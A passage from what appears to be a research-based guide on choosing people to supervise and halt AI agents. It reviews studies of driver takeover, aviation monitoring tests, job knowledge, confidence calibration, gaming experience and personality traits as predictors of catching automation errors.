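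Schnebelen and colleagues then looked for the best combination of 15 measures, which included age and driving experience, by comparing all 32,767 possible sets. The winning set had five:

| Measure | Effect of scoring one standard deviation better or higher on the odds of avoiding a crash |
|---|---|
| Spatial working memory (Corsi) | up by 56% |
| Hand-eye coordination (following a moving ball with a mouse) | up by 42% |
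| Distance driven per year | up by 24% |
| Ignoring distractions (Flanker accuracy) | down by 30% |
| Cancelling a response (stop-signal) | down by 34% |

The model classified 71 per cent of drivers correctly, compared with 56 per cent if it had simply predicted that everyone would succeed. It was better at identifying success than failure, and missed 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. If an employer had hired only the 70 people the model predicted would succeed, 29 per cent of them would still have crashed, compared with 44 per cent of the whole group.

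Even this is probably optimistic, because the researchers did not test the finished model on new drivers. They shuffled the data 10,000 times, and no shuffled version predicted as well as the original. But they shuffled only the five measures already selected, so the check doesn't show how well the best of 32,767 sets of measures would predict by chance.

The stop-signal result is the most surprising, because an employer might well choose that test for a job with a stop button, yet the people who did well on it crashed more often. The task measures how fast people cancel their own actions, which is different from stopping a machine. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that drivers with strong inhibitory control shut out the road while reading and then struggled to switch back. They offer this only as a possible explanation and did not track the drivers' eyes to test it. Until someone repeats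 the result, it is a reason to avoid the stop-signal task in selection, but not to prefer people who do badly on it.

In an earlier study, *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested 35 drivers under 35 and 35 over 65 in Japan. A truck blocking the lane came into view 100 metres ahead of a simulated car travelling at 25 metres a second. This left drivers four seconds, even less than in the previous study. They faced the truck with and without a listening task beforehand. The researchers measured how steadily people steered and how many seconds they were from a collision when they changed lanes.

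Without the listening task, people who were more accurate at updating their working memory steered more steadily (a correlation of 0.26 in size). With the task, steadier steering went with losing less performance when switching between mental tasks (0.29). No ability correlated significantly with the time left before a collision, which is closer to what an employer cares about. The two significant results are also weak evidence. Five ability scores, two driving measures and two conditions give 20 correlations, and chance alone would make about one of them significant. The researchers also pooled the two age groups. Older drivers scored lower on several of the tests and steered less steadily, so part of each correlation may reflect age.

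### Silent failures and the same person's good and bad moments

In both experiments, an alert warned the driver that something was wrong. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested drivers without an alert in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it drove itself round a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the car began to drift off course. The drift was sometimes steep enough to take the car off the road in just over two seconds, and sometimes too slight to do so before the trial ended. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each did this 192 times, half of them while also listening for target letters.

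Participants nearly always kept the car on the road, but they knew that failures were coming and had little else to look at. They waited longer when the drift was gentler. The researchers' model implies an average response after about 1.1 seconds when the car would leave the road in 2.2 seconds, and about 5.8 seconds when it would leave in 9.6 seconds. Listening for letters made responses a little later and more variable.

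Mole and colleagues estimated that 61 per cent of the variability in response timing lay within drivers and about 35 per cent between them; the rest was uncertainty in the model. This result is important for selection because the same driver, facing the same kind of failure, was sometimes quick and sometimes slow, and these swings were larger than the differences between drivers' averages.

A test given before hiring can predict only the differences between people. If we treat the two percentages as shares of variance, a single response has a reliability of about 0.36, which limits any test's correlation with it to about 0.60. If a working memory test correlates 0.43 with people's long-run averages, it would correlate about 0.26 with their responses to one particular failure. This is close to the correlation of 0.21 between the French drivers' Corsi scores and their responses to a single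 emergency, though that may be a coincidence.

The calculation is rough. After the researchers removed one participant, 19 were left, aged 20 to 32, and Mole and colleagues warn that a small sample can underestimate how much people differ. Applicants of all ages and backgrounds would probably differ more. Still, the result suggests that choosing a better overseer will improve average performance but leave considerable risk in each emergency. A second overseer, an alarm or a slower system may do more than a stricter test to reduce the risk from moments when an overseer performs poorly.

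It also affects how an employer should test candidates. An employer can learn little about a person from one simulated failure, but the person's average score across ten would have a reliability of about 0.85 under the same assumptions.

### Monitoring tests for controllers and pilots

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has spent years trying to measure how well people monitor. It carries out around 10,000 psychological assessments a year, mainly of pilots and air traffic controllers, according to its *Aviation and Space Psychology test centre* page. In *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation*, Hasse, Bruder and colleagues (2009) argued that computerisation would make accurate monitoring a key challenge for both professions, and set out to identify which applicants monitor well before they are hired.

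Their group built a simplified air traffic simulation that requires no experience of flying or air traffic control. Sometimes the automation guides the traffic while the candidate watches, and sometimes the candidate guides it by hand. A camera records where the candidate looks. Key presses alone don't show whether someone who does nothing for ten minutes is watching properly or daydreaming.

Researchers divide monitoring into phases, and the gaze measures that best indicate performance differ between them. Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012), in *How to measure monitoring performance of pilots and air traffic controllers*, found that how long people looked at things separated good from poor performers during orientation, when they were familiarizing themselves with the situation. During detection, the share of glances that went to relevant areas was the better predictor. In *Eye-Tracking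 measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, applicants for controller training focused more on relevant areas during orientation and anticipation than in the other phases. The researchers concluded that selection should assess those two phases separately. For a person overseeing an AI agent, the equivalent would be reading the agent's instructions and plan before it starts, and checking the step where trouble is likely before the agent reaches it.

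For an employer who already tests reasoning and memory, a monitoring test is worth the extra time only if it picks up something those tests miss. Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff, in *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, reanalysed data from 90 job candidates to examine how monitoring relates to other abilities. Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues (2015), in *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators*, moved this work towards a usable test. However, the criterion in the eye-tracking studies was performance in the simulation, on the same day and in the same sort of task, rather than success in training or routine work, let alone in an emergency. DLR still describes the successful use of eye tracking in selection and training as an aim.

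Training may also change which applicants monitor best, if people can learn where to look. Barzantny (2018), in *Training Operational Monitoring in Future ATCOs Using Eye Tracking*, expects that future air traffic controllers will need training to take over when automation fails.

In the X-ray Object Recognition Test for airport screeners, candidates see X-ray images of bags for a few seconds each and say whether each bag contains a gun or a knife. Most people know the shapes of these weapons, so the score depends mainly on visual ability rather than training. The images vary in how the weapon is turned, how much other objects cover it and how cluttered the bag is. The test is meant to predict performance in routine work, since screeners look for forbidden objects all day. Some of the bags are harmless, so an employer can calculate both hits and false alarms. But candidates judge each still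 image on its own, whereas an overseer has to follow what an AI system has been doing and work out what it will do next.

### Pilots, cyber soldiers and the choice of criterion

Researchers have long studied pilot selection, but much of their work concerns who completes training. Maschke and Hormann (1988), in *The validity of a psychological selection procedure for aerospace operators*, followed 399 student airline pilots recruited through a psychological selection procedure, and 349 of them completed flight training. That completion rate doesn't by itself show how much the tests contributed, because nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would also have finished.

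Performance in a flight simulator is a criterion closer to the work. Schuhfried's *airline pilots* page cites a 2007 study in which a combination of tests correlated 0.79 with simulator performance. The tests covered reasoning, spatial ability, working memory, stress tolerance and coordination. Schuhfried sells such tests, and 0.79 is far higher than the other results here. A combination of tests weighted to fit one group usually has a lower correlation in the next, so an employer should ask for a result from a new group of candidates before relying on the figure.

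Cyber soldiers, whose tasks include detecting intrusions into computer networks, may have the job closest to supervising software agents. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (Lif, Sommestad and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-hour test that the Swedish Armed Forces added to their general ability test. Half of the added test measures knowledge of computers, and the other half measures reasoning, mathematics, analytic ability and error identification, for example by having candidates spot differences in code.

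Sixty-two conscripts took the test, 30 started training and 27 finished. The general ability test alone predicted 20 per cent of the variation in their course scores (a correlation of about 0.45), and both tests together predicted 34 per cent (about 0.58), after an adjustment for range restriction. The gain is encouraging, but it is based on 27 people, and the published summary doesn't separate the contribution of ability from that of knowledge. Some courses included group assignments, which may have distorted individual scores.

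The criterion was again training success. For routine work, Lif and colleagues cite a study of 139 people in cyber security, in which superiors' ratings correlated 0.29 with problem-solving ability and 0.23 with the ability to detect errors. These correlations are lower than those for course results, as one might expect when the criterion is a superior's opinion of everyday work rather than an exam. None of this research on pilots or cyber staff used performance in real emergencies as the criterion.

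### Does a good watcher stop the system in time?

Working memory correlated with both monitoring and overall performance with automation in the Air Force meta-analysis, and it was the strongest predictor in the French drivers' model. This gives some support to the assumption that whoever is best at watching a system will also be best at stopping it. A plausible reason is that a person who has kept track of the situation doesn't have to work out what is happening when the alarm sounds. After the drive, Schnebelen and colleagues asked their participants which vehicles had been around them and how fast they were going, and those who had avoided a crash remembered more.

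Other results conflict with these. The French drivers also took a test in which they tracked four moving balls among four identical ones, which resembles watching several agents at once, but the best model did not include their scores on it. In the Japanese study, the abilities associated with steadier steering had no detectable link with the safety margin.

These experiments can't settle the matter, because watching was not the drivers' main job. The French drivers were reading, and both groups received an alert, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the experiments were about handover, not error detection. The Leeds drivers did have to detect the error themselves, but the researchers did not test their abilities. The missing study would give the same people a monitoring test and then a series of silent failures. DLR's simulation comes closest,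 since candidates both watch the traffic and control it.

The Leeds results also suggest why a person could have one of the two skills without the other. Drivers did not correct gentle drifts for several seconds, and Mole and colleagues think people may let small signs of error add up before they act. An overseer who responds late may therefore have noticed the fault early and waited for more evidence. In signal detection terms, this person has good sensitivity and a high threshold. An employer can probably learn more about sensitivity than about threshold from memory and reasoning tests.

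Hand-eye coordination matters less for AI overseers than it did for the French drivers, who had to steer between moving cars, because an overseer halts an agent by pressing one button. Deciding to press it is harder, and a monitoring test in which candidates only report faults doesn't test that decision. An employer can test it by having candidates stop the simulated system themselves.

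## Subject knowledge, experience and self-confidence

Tests of memory and reasoning don't measure what a candidate knows about the work. Someone with an excellent memory who knows nothing about bookkeeping could watch an agent ignore a refund and not notice anything wrong. Employers therefore often look for people who know the work, and if they can't find any, they may settle for experience with AI or a confident manner. Experiments suggest that people who know the work catch more AI errors, but there is little evidence that experience with AI or a confident manner helps.

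### Supervising a coding agent

The most direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each supervised a coding agent through six short Python programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, a planted fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied.

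In the billing task, for example, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The checks passed, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The six people who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 16.7 per cent, the 23 intermediates 39.1 per cent and the seven advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. The correlation between self-rated skill and success was 0.34. Experience with AI agents did not predict success, and people who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough than people who rarely did.

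These groups are tiny. The beginners' figure comes from two catches in about a dozen attempts, and a third would have raised it to about 25 per cent. With 36 people, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from almost zero to about 0.6. Participants also rated their own skill, which job applicants might overstate. The task mattered more than skill did. Participants caught 75 per cent of the billing defects but only 8 per cent of those in a scheduling task.

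The participants also weren't responding to an emergency. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An overseer with thirty seconds couldn't check code in this way, and nobody knows whether the advanced programmers would still do better under such a deadline. The comparison between skill groups also covers only faulty code, so it provides no evidence about false halts.

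### Experts, novices and wrong advice

There is similar evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
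|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI was right. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy with a reliable system would therefore hardly notice the value of an experienced overseer. But even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI misled them. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55 per cent, although they had the information they needed to catch the automation's mistakes.

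Experts may also reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring background made teaching decisions with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The novices followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its errors. The tutors sometimes dismissed correct suggestions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

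*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares professionals doing a dermatology task with non-experts doing an art task. When people were right and the AI was wrong, the professionals kept their answer about 85 per cent of the time and the non-experts 67 per cent. When people were wrong and the AI was right, the professionals switched to the correct answer 10 per cent of the time and the non-experts 31 per cent. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not be the cause of these differences. Within the art group, though, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42).

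Experts may catch more AI errors partly because they override more readily, which in signal detection terms is a lower threshold. The mammogram results point the other way, since the experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better and lost no accuracy on correct ones. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, knowledge was also linked to sensitivity (the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones) and not to the threshold, but the question is still open.

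### What experience with AI teaches

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people who have used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for around ten sessions interrupt it in about 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users do so in around 9 per cent. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving its actions, in over 40 per cent of sessions compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

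The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of steps alone. Neither interpretation shows that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user wanted to take over or already had enough help. People who reach hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

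Experience might teach so little partly because people rarely find out about the errors they miss. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, no less often than the one that was always right (38 per cent).

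A silent defect, by definition, gives no feedback. After the coding participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, their catch rate rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent, although practice may explain part of the gain. Years of AI use alone are therefore weak evidence, and an employer who wants to give credit for experience with AI should ask whether the candidate regularly found out when the AI had been wrong.

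Knowledge of the task looks more useful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated each user's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediates and above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices' and 15 per cent of experts' ended in verified success. Occupation mattered less, with people in software occupations succeeding in about 30 per cent of sessions and everyone else in about 26 per cent.

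This evidence is partly circular, because Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it. The evidence also concerns finishing tasks, which is different from catching faults. Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. If oversight follows the same pattern, an employer could use a knowledge test to exclude people who don't understand the work, and use other tools to choose among the rest.

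### Building a job knowledge test

A job knowledge test consists of questions that a person must be able to answer to do the job. To build one for overseers, the employer would first list what the system does and how it can fail, using incident records and interviews with people who know the work. Experts would then write questions on each kind of failure, with more questions on the common and harmful ones. Other experts would answer them independently, and the employer would discard any question on which they disagreed. Finally, the employer would try the remaining questions on people of varying skill and drop those that everyone gets right or that strong candidates get wrong as often as weak ones, since they don't help distinguish between candidates.

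The coding study is a useful guide to what the questions should cover, because Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect. The third column lists suggested questions based on the 43 misses.

| Where the check broke down | Misses | A question that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 | What do these checks leave out? |
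| The person checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 | What is most likely to go wrong in this task? |
| The person tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 | Which input would expose an error in the refunds? |
| The person produced the revealing result but misread it | 5 | Is this output correct? |
| The person recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 | What should you do now? |

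In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Most of the questions should therefore be about how the work goes wrong, and fewer about how AI models function. For example, an assessor could describe the billing code and ask which entry would best show whether it handles refunds: a charge alone, a charge and a cancelled charge, or a charge and an equal refund. The correct answer is the charge and equal refund, because the other two would not reveal the defect.

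As in any test of overseers, some of the outputs that candidates judge should be correct. For a time-pressured post, some questions also need a short time limit, since someone who takes five minutes to apply their knowledge won't stop an agent that deletes records in thirty seconds. The employer has to revise the test whenever the system changes.

### Scoring confidence

In the coding study, confidence was a poor guide to whether participants had resolved a defect. For 79 per cent of the missed silent defects with a confidence rating, participants had rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they missed. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so an interviewer who favoured confident candidates would not reliably have picked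 the skilled ones.

An employer can usefully measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person who is 80 per cent sure of each of many answers gets about 80 per cent of them right. The employer asks people to rate their confidence as a percentage after each answer, as Jones and colleagues did with a slider from 0 to 100. The simplest score is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, and a positive result means overconfidence.

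That score misses whether the person knows which of their answers are doubtful. The Brier score takes this into account:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence as a proportion, and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three candidates each get 12 of 20 four-option questions right:

| Candidate | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
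|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 20 | 12 | 30 points | 0.33 |
| B | 60% on all 20 | 12 | None | 0.24 |
| C | 90% on ten, 30% on ten | 9 and 3 | None | 0.15 |

A knowledge test alone would rank them equally. B is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good answers from bad ones, whereas C knows when to look again or call a colleague. The Brier score also discourages bluffing, and employers should tell candidates beforehand that they get their best expected score by stating their true confidence.

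Twenty questions are too few to measure calibration well. Someone who would get 60 per cent right in the long run will often, by luck, score ten points higher or lower on such a test. A hundred questions would cut the typical error from about 11 points to about 5. Calibration on a written test may also not carry over to responding to an alarm at three in the morning, and no study seems to have checked this with AI overseers.

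Self-ratings may be more useful on the job than in selection. Sixteen participants in a coding task caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than those who gave themselves low ratings. An overseer's remark that they rushed today's checks is therefore worth acting on, but a candidate's claim to be thorough is of little use.

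### Video game experience

In the Air Force meta-analysis, video game experience correlated 0.30 with performance when working with automation, a higher correlation than for any Big Five personality trait. Researchers usually measured experience by asking how often and how long people had played over a recent period, such as six months, so the measure reflects interest in games more than skill at them.

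Researchers disagree about why gamers do better. One explanation is that games train attention and memory. Brady and colleagues call the most-cited paper for this view very misleading, because its causal claim rests on comparing heavy players with people who never play, and the two groups may have differed from the start. They cite a later meta-analysis that found only low correlations between gaming skill and cognitive ability and no evidence that playing improves ability. Critics say that comparing such extreme groups exaggerates the link, and defenders of the training effect have replied that the effect depends on which games people play. Gamers may also do better because they find supervising automated systems less stressful.

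For now, gaming experience is a poor selection criterion. Its value to an employer depends on why gamers do better. If they have better working memory, a memory test would measure that directly and would not penalise people with good memories who don't play. If they are more familiar with game-like simulators, the advantage may disappear when the overseer reads text logs. Brady and colleagues also note that there is no validated measure of gaming experience, and applicants can easily make up the number of hours they have played.

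### Whether expertise lasts

Choosing overseers for their knowledge may not work for long if they lose it on the job. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent through practice, and that AI systems now do the work that provided it. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. Overseers do less of the work unaided as the system improves.

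The argument is plausible, but the article has no measurements of its own. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were getting rusty, but one comment is weak evidence. In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. This suggests that detailed coding skills are most at risk, because users still practise planning but get little practice with the details. The silent defects were in these details, such as the scheduling fault that only one participant in 12 caught, which was caused by a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than".

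The long-term value of a knowledge test in selection depends heavily on whether overseers all lose skill at the same rate. If they do, the best-informed applicants will still be the best-informed overseers three years later, though all of them will catch fewer faults. If some forget much faster than others, scores from the hiring test will gradually stop predicting who knows most. Employers can find out by retesting overseers every year with a new version of the test. The World Economic Forum article also recommends regular practice without the AI system, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot.

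## Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires ask what people usually do, whereas tests of ability and knowledge measure what they can do when they try. The difference matters in a job that consists mostly of waiting, because someone who knows bookkeeping thoroughly and reasons well can still stop paying attention in the third quiet hour of a shift or panic when the alarm sounds. In laboratory studies of automation, people who describe themselves as careful and calm do somewhat better on average. But the link is weaker than for working memory, and the benefit of carefulness seems to disappear when people have to handle several tasks at once. Most of the evidence also comes from volunteers, who weren't competing for a job and so had less reason to exaggerate their strengths.

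### How a Big Five questionnaire works

Most of the research uses the Big Five, which describes personality using five broad traits. Conscientious people are self-disciplined, careful and reliable. People high in neuroticism are prone to anxiety and other negative emotions, and psychologists call the opposite end of this trait emotional stability. Extraverts are outgoing and energetic, agreeable people are cooperative and trusting, and people high in openness like novelty and reflection.

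To measure a trait, researchers write many statements about everyday behaviour and ask large groups of people how far they agree with each. They keep the statements whose answers correlate with each other and discard those that relate just as strongly to another trait. A conscientiousness scale might include "I check my work before handing it in" and "I leave jobs unfinished". Disagreeing with the second statement raises the score, so a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle. Brady and colleagues, whose Air Force meta-analysis also covered personality, say that scales usually have 10 or 20 statements per trait.

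The score is the sum or average of the answers, and it means little until the employer compares it with other people's. Suppose a candidate averages 3.9 out of 5 for conscientiousness. If a large comparison group averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the candidate is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean and scores higher than about 73 per cent of that group. The choice of comparison group matters, because the same candidate might be only average among train drivers.

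Employers sometimes confuse this kind of questionnaire with a clinical one, which screens for mental disorder by asking about symptoms such as hearing voices or being unable to get out of bed. Nearly all healthy people score close to the bottom of a clinical questionnaire, so the small differences between them are mostly due to chance. Within legal limits, an employer can use one to identify the few applicants who need a medical assessment, but not to rank the rest. A Big Five questionnaire spreads healthy people out along each trait. A high neuroticism score means that someone worries more than most people, and is not a diagnosis.

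### Carefulness and calm in work with automation

In the meta-analysis, conscientiousness had the highest correlation of the Big Five with performance when working with automation, at 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42). At that correlation, an employer who picks the more conscientious of two random candidates would get the better performer about 58 times in 100, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 64. Neuroticism correlated −0.17 with performance and agreeableness 0.15. Brady and colleagues emphasise that few studies have examined these links, and present the results as a summary to guide future research.

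Conscientiousness correlated 0.19 with performance on monitoring tasks but −0.07 with multitasking performance, and the multitasking correlation was negative in every study the team found. A correlation of −0.07 is too small to matter much in hiring, but it suggests that an employer can't count on conscientious people to do better in every kind of oversight.

Brady and colleagues suspect that conscientious people get absorbed in details and are reluctant to leave work to automation. They cite an experiment by Lin (2017) in which more conscientious people relied less on the automation when the workload was high, judged less accurately and missed more tasks. They think training could reduce the problem by showing people when the automation is helpful.

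If this is right, the value of conscientiousness depends on how the employer designs the job. A habit of double-checking should help an overseer who monitors one agent moving money between accounts. But an overseer responsible for twelve agents is multitasking, and one who checks every line of the first agent's log may not reach the agent that is deleting records. The experiments may also overstate the harm done by checking, because participants score higher when they leave an accurate system alone.

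Neuroticism was more consistent, correlating −0.15 with monitoring and −0.16 with multitasking. It was also by far the strongest predictor of stress among the Big Five. People high in neuroticism likely perform worse because they become more anxious during the task, and the anxiety takes up working memory they need. Self-reported stress tolerance correlated only 0.03 with multitasking, and a stated preference for doing several things at once correlated only 0.06. Asking candidates directly whether they are good under pressure therefore seems to be of little use.

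Extraversion correlated −0.15 with monitoring, perhaps because outgoing people find it harder to sit alone watching a screen. For overall performance with automation, the average correlation was near zero, but the interval ran from −0.44 to 0.36, so either introverts or extraverts could have a considerable advantage. Openness had no clear relation to performance, but Brady and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people who scored high on one part of it, a liking for new activities, reacted more slowly and less accurately in highly automated flying tasks. The team suggests that such people prefer to reflect, which could be a handicap when they have only seconds to act.

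Coping style correlated more strongly with monitoring performance than any of the Big Five did. The correlation was 0.34 for task-focused coping, which means trying to solve the problem that is causing the stress, and −0.33 for avoidance, which means trying to ignore or forget it. These correlations may partly reflect how the task went, because the usual questionnaire, the Coping Inventory for Task Situations, concerns coping with a particular task. If people fill it in afterwards, those who found the task easy may report that they concentrated on it, and those who struggled may report that they gave up. To use coping style for selection, an employer would need evidence from people who described theirs before they saw the task.

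### Boredom proneness and a doubtful sign

Proneness to boredom ought to be an important trait for this job. According to *Boredom at Work* (1985), jobs are particularly difficult to staff when long periods of inactivity end in emergencies that demand fast, accurate decisions, as in security guarding. Predator drone operators have a similar problem. Their shifts can last up to 12 hours, and they spend most of that time watching while automated systems keep the aircraft running, according to PsyPost's *driving drones can be a drag*.

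The meta-analysis reports a positive correlation of 0.31 between boredom proneness and performance with automation, but Brady and colleagues' explanation makes sense only if easily bored people do worse. They say that boredom proneness is related to vigilance and attention, which are hard to maintain over long periods of monitoring, and they cite research linking the trait to failures of attention. If the correlation really is positive, people who get bored easily work better with automation, and employers should look for them. Most likely, the report gives the size of the correlation correctly but lost a minus sign, or some studies scored the scale in reverse. Another possibility is that easily bored people did do better because the experiments kept them busy.

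An employer should not use the figure in either direction until someone rechecks the original studies. Even if the sign is corrected, the figure might not apply to a long shift. Brady and colleagues note that most experiments are too short to bore people, and that one that did found more distraction and slower reactions. The review *Boredom in the Workplace* also calls for more experiments that resemble a boring working environment. For now, an employer can learn more by watching how a candidate performs at the end of a long, quiet test than by asking whether they get bored.

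### Decisions after two days of stress

The studies in the meta-analysis mostly tested people who were rested and comfortable. Sekel, Beckner and colleagues (2023), in *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress*, instead put male members of the US military through 48 hours of physical work on half their usual food and about 3.7 hours of sleep a night. The men took a test of tactical decisions before this period and again near its end. In each of 18 trials, they read a description of a situation, watched a video that either fitted or contradicted it, and then had 105 seconds to type a plan. Three trained graders gave each plan up to eight points for things such as recognising that the situation had changed and explaining a new approach.

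The average score hardly changed, from 69.0 to 68.1, but individuals differed. The researchers compared 28 men whose scores rose with 20 whose scores fell. Both groups averaged 69 at the start, but the first ended at 76 and the second at 56. The men had filled in a Big Five questionnaire and a 25-item resilience scale before the stress began. The last column below is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

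| Trait | Men whose decisions improved | Men whose decisions got worse | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 32.4 | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| Neuroticism | 12.4 | 24.5 | 1.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 38.3 | 30.4 | 1.5 |
| Resilience | 87.7 | 80.2 | 0.7 |

The groups did not differ in openness or agreeableness. They also did not differ significantly in tests of memory, reasoning and vigilance, either before the stress or in how their results changed during it. This suggests that personality may predict something about decisions under stress that short ability tests miss.

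But the gaps are so large that they are hard to believe without a replication. The average man in the improving group was more extraverted than about 98 per cent of the other group, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.73. Correlations between personality and performance are rarely half that size. The result is more surprising because the men were judged on the change between two test days, which contains the random error of both days and should blur the differences between the groups. There was also no control group that took the test twice without the stress, so nobody knows how many of the men would have improved or got worse anyway. Aerobic fitness separated the groups even more sharply than extraversion did, and might explain part of the link with personality.

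Sekel and colleagues may also have misdescribed the questionnaire. They say it has 240 statements scored from 1 to 5. With 48 statements per trait, the lowest possible score for a trait would be 48, yet all the averages are below 40. They probably used the 60-item version, scored from 0 to 4.

The result for extraversion seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which extraverts were slightly worse at monitoring. Sekel and colleagues suggest that extraverts socialized more with the group during the study and that this protected them from the effects of stress. If so, the advantage may not carry over to an overseer who works alone at night. The study and the meta-analysis agree better on neuroticism and conscientiousness, at least in direction.

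The test also differs from halting an AI system. The men had nearly two minutes to write a plan, the scenarios covered matters such as relations with local civilians, and a bad answer had no consequences. The criterion was improvement rather than the quality of the final decision. An overseer whose score drops from 100 to 90 under stress is better than one whose score rises from 50 to 60, so an employer who selected for stability alone could hire the wrong person.

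### Trust in machines

General personality traits describe how people deal with work and other people. Researchers have also studied attitudes toward machines, which might seem more relevant to an overseer.

Trust in automation is the expectation that a system will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain. In Brady and colleagues' analysis, agreeable and conscientious people report more of it. Trust is hard to use in selection because more is not always better. People who trust a system too much stop checking it, while those who trust it too little ignore good warnings and waste time on needless checks. If people at both ends perform badly and those in the middle perform well, the correlation between trust and performance can be close to zero even though trust strongly affects performance. The right level also depends on the system, so an employer can't set an ideal score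 in advance.

The *perfect automation schema* is a set of beliefs about how machines work, made up of high expectations and all-or-none beliefs. People with high expectations agree with statements such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance". People with all-or-none beliefs think that a system that makes one error is broken. In the meta-analysis, high expectations correlated moderately with self-reported trust, while all-or-none beliefs had almost no correlation with it. Brady and colleagues warn that the findings could be biased because the same researchers conducted all of these studies. An earlier study, however, found that people with strong all-or-none beliefs trusted a system more at first and lost trust faster once it made errors.

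Both beliefs could harm oversight, but the meta-analysis does not estimate how well either one predicts correct halts. An overseer who expects perfection might explain away a strange log entry and fail to halt the agent when needed. An overseer with all-or-none beliefs might respond to one harmless mistake by halting the agent every few minutes. These examples are guesses about behaviour based on studies of attitudes.

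*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on trust. Fifty undergraduates solved 14 Python problems with suggestions from an AI assistant, six of which were deliberately wrong. Students who trusted AI more beforehand were not significantly more likely to accept the wrong suggestions. Trust in the assistant after the task did correlate with accepting them, at 0.44, but an employer can't measure this later trust when hiring. It may also be as much a result of accepting wrong suggestions as a cause, since students who didn't notice the errors had no reason to lose trust in the assistant.

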